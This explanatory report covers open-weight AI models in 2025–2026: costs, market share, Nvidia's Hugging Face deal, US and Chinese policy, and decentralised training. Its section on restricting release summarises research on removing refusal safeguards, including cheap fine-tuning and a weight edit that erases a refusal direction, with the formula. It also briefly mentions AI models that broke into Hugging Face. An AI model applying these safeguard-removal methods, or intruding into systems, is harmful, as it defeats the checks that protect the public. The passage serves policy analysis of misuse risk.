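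Data centres have also made home machines more expensive. AI chips use stacks of very fast memory, and the manufacturer Micron estimates that a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Manufacturers moved capacity to the fast memory because it was more profitable, and the price of PC memory more than doubled in the last months of 2025. That December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. The shortage was still a leading topic in September 2026 on Tom's Hardware, the news site that published *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

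Each extra dollar in the price of a gigabyte of memory adds $16 to the cost of an ordinary laptop and more than $500 to the cost of a machine that can hold a model with a trillion weights. People who want to avoid depending on the large AI companies are competing with them to buy the same memory.

### What fits on a laptop

If a laptop with 16 GB of memory reserves 6 GB for the operating system, other programs and the text of a conversation, the remaining 10 GB can hold about 20 billion weights at four bits each, roughly the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. A model like this can summarise a letter, draft a reply, translate, write a short program or find a clause in a lease. It stores fewer facts than a large model because it has fewer weights, and it is more likely to go wrong partway through a long task.

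Small models have improved quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that lag still holds, a person with a good gaming PC at the end of 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best closed models of late 2025. But such a PC, whose graphics card has up to 32 GB of its own memory, is more powerful than what most people have.

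An expensive laptop with 96 or 128 GB of memory can hold gpt-oss-120B, which needs about 60 GB. Epoch AI scores that model, released in August 2025, at 141. GPT-4 scored 126 when OpenAI launched it in March 2023, and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 129. The laptop's owner can keep a better model, permanently and offline, than the one OpenAI was selling less than a year before gpt-oss-120B came out.

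Open-weight models are still well behind the current frontier. In a September comparison by Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's older index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

Some uses do not need frontier models, and in two cases people have gained abilities they could not have rented from an AI company. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on their phone, without a signal. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for a language that large companies have little commercial reason to serve, and licenses them so that the recordings stay with the communities that made them.

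### A third of the work and 4% of the money

Mozilla estimates that open models do roughly a third of AI work and puts their share of revenue at only 4%. The two numbers probably describe different periods. The revenue figure matches *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. From May to September 2025, open models had just over 4% of the revenue there and about a fifth of the use, measured in tokens. Their share of tokens later rose to nearly a third.

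More recent data from Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications, show almost the same two figures for a single month. The table also includes the Menlo Ventures survey of American companies described at the start.

| Data | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May–September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
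| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

The Vercel figures come from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. They imply that the average open-model token cost about a tenth as much as the average closed-model token. Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending.

None of these sources represents all AI use. OpenRouter handles about 1% of spending on running models, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that its customers are unusually willing to use open ones. But what people run on their own machines doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. A third is a reasonable estimate of open models' share among developers who choose between models, but it's probably too high for AI use in general, since most people just use ChatGPT or Gemini.

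The people who download models are mostly developers. In the survey behind Mozilla's report, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51% had put an open model into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. The difficulties they named included the cost of computing (27%), maintenance (24%) and models that were not good enough (17%). Larger companies were hardly more likely than small ones to get an open model into production, so money alone does not solve the problem. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but these results do not help its case.

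Chinese companies make most of the open models that people use. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China. The best-known Chinese makers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. American companies also release open models, but Raschka finds that the best American one, Ergo, is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

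Hosting companies gain as well, as Amazon did from Redis. Fireworks, which runs open models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August. Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Ordinary customers of those businesses usually use an open model as part of a product, and may not know which model it is.

### Openness and concentration

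David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker predicted much of this in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accept that an open model can let people inspect, reuse and build on it. But they argue that these freedoms do not by themselves give everyone access to AI or create real competition, because a few companies still control the compute, the data, the software used to build models (such as Meta's PyTorch) and the means of reaching customers. When outsiders build with a company's tools, the company can absorb their improvements cheaply and hire people who already know its methods. They also accuse companies of using the word "open" to ask for lighter regulation.

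They were right about compute, and so was Amodei when he later argued that open weights move power to whoever owns the chips. The spending figures also support their view of distribution. They were less accurate about who could build a strong model, since DeepSeek and Moonshot overtook Meta within three years. R1 and K3 gave users a choice that the largest American companies had not planned to offer.

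Supporters of open models reply that the option to switch gives customers power over a closed supplier's prices even if they never switch. Suppose a firm can check a contract with an open model for $1, and a closed model saves $4 of an employee's time by making fewer mistakes. The firm will pay up to $5 for the closed model, plus the cost of switching. Once an open model makes equally few mistakes, that limit falls to $1 plus the cost of switching, which benefits everyone who buys the closed service.

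Mozilla estimates that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in the three years to July 2026 (Business Standard, 2026). It attributes much of the drop to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, whose low prices in 2024 forced other companies to respond.

But OpenAI had begun cutting prices before either had much effect. Cloutier and colleagues point out that it built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, and both came out before Llama 3.1. Closed companies also compete with one another. In November 2026 OpenAI priced its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% below its predecessor, matching the price of Claude Fable 5.2. No open model was close to either in capability. Open models have probably made older levels of capability cheaper than they would otherwise be, but nobody has measured by how much.

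The threat to leave also works only if suppliers believe it. According to MIT Sloan, customers in Nagle and Yue's study passed up savings of 70% by staying with closed models. Habit, the trouble of switching, or fear that the cheaper model will fail may explain some of this. A company that sees its customers ignore such savings has little reason to cut its prices further.

The open model isn't always cheaper, either. K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, a lower-priced OpenAI model that scores 57 on the Intelligence Index, 11 points more than K3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A customer who cares only about price and quality would choose Sol.

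Open models don't limit the price of tasks that only the best closed models can do. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that open models are permanently catching up because closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If that is right, open models will only hold down the price of last year's abilities. That still helps a tenant who has a lease to check, but it is less useful to a small company whose competitor can afford Fable 5.2.

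Releasing a model's weights also limits its developer's control over prices. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, the first such increase by a leading open developer in Mozilla's records. Any host with enough chips could continue to charge less for the models whose weights DeepSeek had already released. A chip shortage could delay newer models, however. EconoTimes reported in late November that Z.ai's next model, expected that month, might not appear until 2027 because of American limits on advanced computing.

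## Who controls open models: the 2026 disputes

DeepSeek can't take back the weights it has released, but most people who want them go to one website, Hugging Face. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026. Meanwhile, American and Chinese officials were deciding how far the law should restrict open models. The earlier list of ways to capture a technology includes both purchase and law.

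### What Nvidia is buying

Hugging Face stores AI model files and gives each model a page with a description, a licence and a download count. When a programmer names a model in one line of code, much AI software automatically downloads the weights from Hugging Face unless the programmer specifies another source. The company also runs models for paying customers and passes some requests to other hosting companies. In February 2026 it hired the team behind llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run models on their own computers.

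In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that Nvidia would buy the company. He wrote that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, and that Clément Delangue, who runs it, came to him. A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*).

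About $11.9 billion of the $12.93 billion price goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion is for retaining employees. Nolan puts Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year, so the shareholders will receive about 80 times that. Nvidia presumably expects most of the benefit to come from something other than this revenue.

### Why a chip maker wants free models

The investor Jed Ellerbroek estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*. Several of them, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, are developing their own chips. A business that downloads an open model also needs chips to run it, and usually uses Nvidia's, either on site or through a cloud company.

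Open models can also leave more of a customer's budget for hardware. Suppose a hospital spends $100 a month on AI. If a closed provider keeps $40 as its margin, $60 is left for chips, electricity and other running costs. If several hosts compete to run the same open model and keep only $10, and the hospital still spends the full $100 on AI, $90 is left. Ellerbroek describes this strategy as turning the other layers of the industry into cheap commodities so that the value moves to chips. Amodei predicted this shift of power towards hardware.

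This gives Nvidia a reason to keep Hugging Face open. Nvidia gains if the site it is buying grows, whereas AT&T bought independent telephone companies to remove competing networks. Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year was more than $200 billion, so if a thriving Hugging Face raised Nvidia's sales by 0.1%, the increase would exceed everything Hugging Face earns. Michael Monaghan, another investor quoted by Axios, thinks developers stay on the site because it is neutral between chips.

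Developers could also leave Hugging Face. Anyone may copy most of the popular models to a rival site. Storing the 200 or so most downloaded would cost $4,000 a month at an illustrative monthly price of $20 per terabyte, even if each took up a whole terabyte, though serving the downloads would cost far more. Alibaba already runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China. It would be harder to get programmers to change the software that looks for models on Hugging Face, and to get model makers to publish where fewer people were looking.

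The argument is convincing as long as open models mostly run on Nvidia's chips. If AMD or Google offered a much cheaper way to run them, more downloads would no longer mean more sales for Nvidia, and Nvidia would have a stronger reason to steer developers.

### What the promise leaves out

Huang promised that Hugging Face would accept models from every developer and that users could choose their own software, clouds, hosting companies and chips. "NVIDIA compute will not be required," he wrote. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks executives' promises, compared his statements with Nvidia's filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing commits Nvidia to keeping the platform open, letting people upload and download what they choose, and supporting other chip makers. It omits the sentence about Nvidia compute, which appears on Nvidia's own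 blog.

Huang made no promise about how Hugging Face orders models in its listings, which models it recommends, or which hosting company receives a request when the customer hasn't chosen one. The site could therefore put models tuned for Nvidia's chips at the top of its search results, or send undecided customers to hosts that use those chips, while a version for AMD's chips remained further down. Developers would still be free to choose, but most people accept defaults, as Schneier observed of the internet, and with 3 million models on the site hardly anyone looks far down the list.

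The promise doesn't cover information either. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst quoted by Axios, expects Nvidia to learn which models and datasets are gaining users weeks before the press does. Nvidia has published more than 500 of its own models on the site, so it would see how its competitors' models were doing.

Huang also did not say how long the commitments would last or give users a way to enforce them. Nvidia has reportedly broken a similar pledge. According to a SemiAnalysis report summarised in Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute*, Nvidia bought the start-up LeptonAI in April 2025 and promised to make its core platform open-source by 2026, then abandoned the plan. Yangqing Jia, a well-known AI programmer, left Nvidia over the dispute.

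### The Justice Department's questions

Two people told Reuters that the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The questions run alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on the start-up Groq's technology. If it did, its promise not to require Nvidia hardware on Hugging Face would deserve less trust, but an investigation is not evidence that it did.

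By 29 October the department had neither challenged the purchase nor announced a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). MLex expects the promise of neutrality to be the central issue for US and EU regulators (*Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*). They could make the promise a binding condition of the sale and add rules on ranking and routing, which would do more for developers than a promise in a blog post.

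Nvidia's Hugging Face deal was awaiting clearance on 4 December, and the company still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Developers also find open models through other sites, such as OpenRouter, for which Stripe, a payments company, recently paid more than $7 billion. Stan reports that Nvidia is in talks to buy or invest further in Reflection AI. If both of Nvidia's deals went ahead, it would make the chips, own a leading American developer of open models and run the site where most people look for them.

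### The July letter

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington, who worried about national security and falling behind China. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang argued Americans should embrace Chinese open models rather than ban them. On 24 July he used his first post on X to share an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the letter had 25 corporate signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir. Delangue signed for Hugging Face. A later NVIDIA blog post gives the total as more than 200 companies and organisations.

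According to Huang's summary, the signatories argued that open weights broaden access to AI and spread leadership across companies, institutions and communities. Like Nvidia, many of them have a commercial interest in open models. Microsoft, for example, rents out computers that customers use to run them.

Amodei replied that he did not want a ban on open weights either. He wanted developers to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, whether or not they planned to release the weights. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the public argument suggested. But a compulsory test would in effect ban any model that failed it, so much depends on who sets the pass mark. A fixed standard that any developer can meet would resemble the licences of radio amateurs, while a regulator free to choose between developers would resemble the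 hearings that wore down the college stations.

### The case for restricting release

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) did this to a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a way that needs no further training. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they gave harmful and harmless instructions to 13 open chat models and recorded the lists of numbers that each model computed on the way to its answer. They averaged the lists for each kind of instruction and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction r that marks a request as one to refuse. They then replaced each table of weights W that adds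 to the model's running calculation with

W′ = W − r rᵀW

For any input x, the new output's component along r is rᵀWx − (rᵀr)(rᵀWx), which is zero because rᵀr = 1. The edited model can no longer represent the signal for refusal, so it mostly answers.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But OpenAI could close an account or change the service, while Moonshot can't correct copies of K3 on other people's servers. A short delay for testing can be worthwhile because the developer can still release the model later but can't undo a release.

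Supporters of open release reply that a model should be judged by the danger it adds to what closed models, search engines and older open models already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that studies of misuse had mostly failed to measure this. The criticism was fair, but models have become much more capable since. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were skilled at hacking, and open models trail closed ones in computer security by only months. Defenders also benefit from open models, as Hugging Face's staff did when they investigated that attack.

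Testing before release is practical, at least for a company with money. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they report that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could do.

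Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

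This evidence supports testing the few most capable models more than it supports restricting open models in general. It gives almost no reason to restrict a model that runs on a laptop and is weaker than the ones people have already downloaded. The biggest gap in Amodei's proposal is that an American test can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights.

### Accusations of copying

American policy had favoured open weights before K3. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the weights yet. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to release open weights.

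On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training a student model on the output of a stronger teacher model. A developer might send a closed model a million programming problems, collect its solutions and train the student to predict them token by token. Worked examples this good would be expensive to get from people, and the developer gets them without seeing the teacher's weights.

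Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

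If the official is right, the progress of open models depends on access to the closed models they compete with, and American companies could slow it by identifying and blocking the accounts that collect answers for distillation. It would be hard to do this without inconveniencing ordinary customers, because a single distillation request looks like any other request. If distillation is only one factor, blocking it would widen the gap somewhat, but Chinese developers would remain competitive.

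These disputes had not led to a general ban by the autumn, and American enterprises were still paying for Chinese open models when Menlo surveyed them in September. At the end of that month, Trump rejected legislation to regulate AI and backed industry self-regulation under an oversight committee, according to the site that published 鲍's report. This outcome favoured users of open models, but it depends on the policy of one administration, which had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's closed models only three months before.

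### China's draft controls

China could also restrict the supply of open models through export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an API. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

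The exemption protects K3, which is already public. Even under simplified licensing, however, a company might need the state's approval before publishing a new model that contains a controlled technology. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal did not immediately stop leading open releases.

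As long as the American and Chinese governments compete, each has a reason to let its companies publish open models. Chinese open models win users abroad, and American officials want an American alternative. Rivalry between European rulers kept printing partly free in a similar way. This incentive would disappear if both governments decided that open frontier models helped their enemies more than their own companies, which they could do without signing an agreement.

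### Developers who change their minds

A developer can also stop releasing weights without government pressure. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then published it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It kept GPT-3 and its successors closed. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August but kept its best models closed.

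Meta moved in the other direction. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open-source AI was the path forward, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. A year later, he described centralisation as the greater worry. Alibaba releases some models openly and keeps others closed. Its small Qwen3.8-27B became the most-liked model on Hugging Face in September 2026, according to a companion article to EconoTimes' report. In November, Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

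OpenAI's return suggests that competition can lead closed developers to release weights again. After DeepSeek's success, OpenAI risked losing developers who wanted weights if it had none to offer. But a company with the world's best model has less reason to give it away than one trying to attract attention, so a developer that catches up may well close its next model. Alibaba's policy is consistent with this.

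In November 2026 the American supply of open models briefly seemed to depend on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who stepped down on 12 November over a scandal in his private life. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called this a major setback and expected Nvidia's generous funding for open models to dry up. He thought Nvidia's financial interest in them would outlast Huang, but that supporting them had been one of Huang's more ambitious personal bets. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the policy had not changed, as IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026) reports. The board reinstated Huang six days later, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

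### What remains open to capture after release

A person who has already downloaded a model keeps it whatever Nvidia, Moonshot or either government does next. How useful the copy remains depends on things that other people control:

| What a user needs | Who could restrict it | Effect on someone who already has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The downloaded copy | Nobody, short of seizing every copy | None |
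| A newer version | The developer or its government | The old model works but falls behind |
| A company to run it | Hosting companies, or a state that regulates them | The user must find another host or buy machines |
| Chips and memory | Manufacturers and export officials | Existing machines work, but replacements may be scarce |
| Permission to use it | The user's own government | Using it becomes a legal risk |
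| A way to find other models | The owner of Hugging Face | None for this model, but alternatives are harder to find |

Users of a large model are exposed on nearly every row. A hospital group that runs K3.1 Pro on rented chips would have to stop if its government banned Chinese models, because auditors, insurers and the cloud company would all enforce the ban. Someone running gpt-oss-20B on a laptop needs no host, and officials would struggle even to detect the model. Copies of small models are therefore the hardest to capture, but they give their owners the least help against an institution that can afford a frontier model.

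## Training AI without a large company's data centre

Users of open-weight models depend on a company such as Moonshot or OpenAI to release the next one. If people could pool their own machines to train large models, they would not have to wait for these releases. Since 2024 several groups have trained models this way, over ordinary internet connections. The largest of these models, from March 2026, scores about as well as a model that Meta released in 2023. Each participant in that run needed a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars, with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

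### Why training chips sit close together

To train a large model quickly, a developer gives copies of it to many groups of chips. Each group processes different text and calculates how every weight in its copy should change. This list of changes, called a gradient, is as long as the list of weights. After each step, the groups average their gradients and apply the result to every copy, which keeps the copies identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update one another several times a second.

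Engineers wire data centres for this traffic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) calculates that the standard method would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights, over such connections.

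Standard training also stops whenever one chip does, because no group of chips can start the next step until all of them have finished. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could put in a spare chip and restart from a saved copy, but volunteers' computers drop out much more often.

### Exchanging updates every few hundred steps

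In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training, which lets each machine work alone for a long time between exchanges:

1. Every machine starts with the same weights and its own share of the text.
2. It trains by itself for a set number of steps, often 100 or more, changing its own copy after each one.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the differences to the others.
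4. The machines average the differences, use the average to update the shared weights, and start again from there.

With M machines, shared weights θ at the start of a round and weights θₘ on machine m at the end of it, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

Suppose three machines start with a weight at 0.50 and finish at 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48. The weight fell by 0.04 on average, so simple averaging would set it to 0.46. DiLoCo adds momentum, so if earlier rounds also lowered this weight, it falls a little further, perhaps to 0.45. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produces much better models than simple averaging.

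Invented but realistic numbers illustrate the saving. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights, each training step takes 10 seconds, and downloads are fast enough to ignore. At 32 bits per number, the model's gradient is 320 gigabits, which takes 89 minutes to upload at 60 megabits a second.

| Method | Computing between exchanges | Uploading | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 10 seconds | 89 minutes | 0.2% |
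| Exchange every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 89 minutes | 48% |
| Same, with numbers rounded to 4 bits | 83 minutes | 11 minutes | 88% |

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, which can keep most of the remaining 11 minutes from delaying training.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average is a less accurate guide to how the weights should change. Epoch AI reads the published tests as showing that going from one group of machines to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same model. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no real loss with eight groups, for models of up to 9 billion weights. Neither result comes from a test with thousands of participants.

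*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) used a variant called SparseLoCo that sends much less data. It divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, about 146 times fewer. The machine stores most of what it left out and adds it to the next round. For a model with 72 billion weights, each participant's update shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

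None of this reduces the memory each participant needs, because each one trains a whole copy of the model. Common training methods use about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, the gradient and some running averages. A model with 72 billion weights therefore needs about 1,150 gigabytes, which is why the Covenant run required such large servers.

Pluralis Research, the start-up behind *Agora*, worked around the memory limit by splitting the model into seven consecutive stages. A contributor's machine holds one stage, receives intermediate results from the stage before it, and passes its own results on. Pluralis compressed these results about a hundredfold, so a gaming PC with a 24-gigabyte graphics card and a good connection could take part.

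### The largest runs

| Run | Weights | Participants | Hardware for each | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 at once | 8 H100s | over the internet |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | approved members | – | over the internet |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | over 800 machines | varied | over the internet |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | 106 billion | one company | 512 H200s in all | one cluster |
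| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | about 17 at once, at least 70 in all | at least 8 B200s | over the internet |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | about 60 at once, 330 machines in all | mostly one consumer graphics card | over the internet, with Pluralis's own servers |

The start-up Prime Intellect made all three INTELLECT models, but trained only the first from scratch. For INTELLECT-2, it took QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. This suits scattered machines because most of them only have to run the model and send back text. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though this kind of training in general may be the cause. INTELLECT-3 started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight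 model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Both later models therefore depended on large developers releasing their weights.

Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the first run on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each. It answered 24.2% correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. INTELLECT-1 answered 32.7% correctly.

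Covenant-72B did far better, scoring 67.1%. The largest Llama 2 scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, about half as many as Llama 2, and its machines spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing. Llama 2 did better on several of the other tests, including common-sense questions, and was already nearly three years old. The result shows that the method works at this size, which many engineers had doubted, but people could already download a comparable model.

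Anyone with the hardware could join the Covenant run without approval. Participants still relied on one company to communicate, because they uploaded their updates to Cloudflare storage and everyone else downloaded them from there.

Pluralis-8B came closest to being a model trained on ordinary people's machines. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, its training run processed 500 billion tokens at 63% of the efficiency of a data centre with H100s. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Demand was higher than the system could handle. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 of them got in, after a median wait of nearly six hours.

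Pluralis controlled more of this run than the word "permissionless" suggests. It used its own server to choose which machines to admit and assign each one to a stage. Only Pluralis's machines ran the first and last stages, and those machines supplied 30% of the computing power during the steadiest part of the run. Pluralis also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If these were as fast as its other machines, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the total.

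The company's longer-term plan also conflicts with the usual case for open weights. Each contributor holds at most one stage of the model, so the network could withhold the complete model from all of them, charge for its use, and share the income among those who trained it. That might pay for larger training runs. But unlike users of K3, contributors could not take the model and leave, and they would depend on whoever ran the network.

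### How far they are behind

Training compute is commonly estimated at six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token. That puts INTELLECT-1 at 6 × 10²² operations and Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10²³. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

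Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close after about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at that scale but doubts that anyone will assemble enough machines this decade.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their current size, based on two earlier projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, it could train a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. Bitcoin's machines cost about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI data centre that could train a frontier model in 2025.

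The two big runs of 2026, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, fell short of the earlier growth trend. If compute had grown 20-fold in a year from the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025, a 2026 run would have used about 10²⁵ operations, some 25 times what Covenant-72B used. Pluralis-8B was smaller than INTELLECT-1. Two runs are too few to show that growth has stopped, but the argument for a quick catch-up relied on the earlier trend.

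### What the same methods do for Google

Google published DiLoCo and has an obvious use for it, because it owns data centres in many places and a single site can rarely get enough electricity for the largest training runs. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than it could have with conventional data exchanges. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required connection speed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84.

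Decoupled DiLoCo also avoids waiting for slow or broken machines. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of machines are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the combined result back while all the groups keep training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Their system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a standard system that could continue with fewer chips after a failure and add chips back later.

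Another reason to expect the largest companies to stay ahead, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, is that they can quickly adopt anything useful that a community project invents. If a new method doubled what everyone could do with their hardware, a company with 300 times as much hardware as the project could still do 300 times as much. The project would also still have to find chips, and very fast memory alone can make up nearly half the cost of an advanced chip.

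Large companies may not need these methods soon. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a training run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. So the methods may not have widened the gap between large companies and everyone else yet, but they make it unlikely that a local power shortage will hold the leaders back while others catch up.

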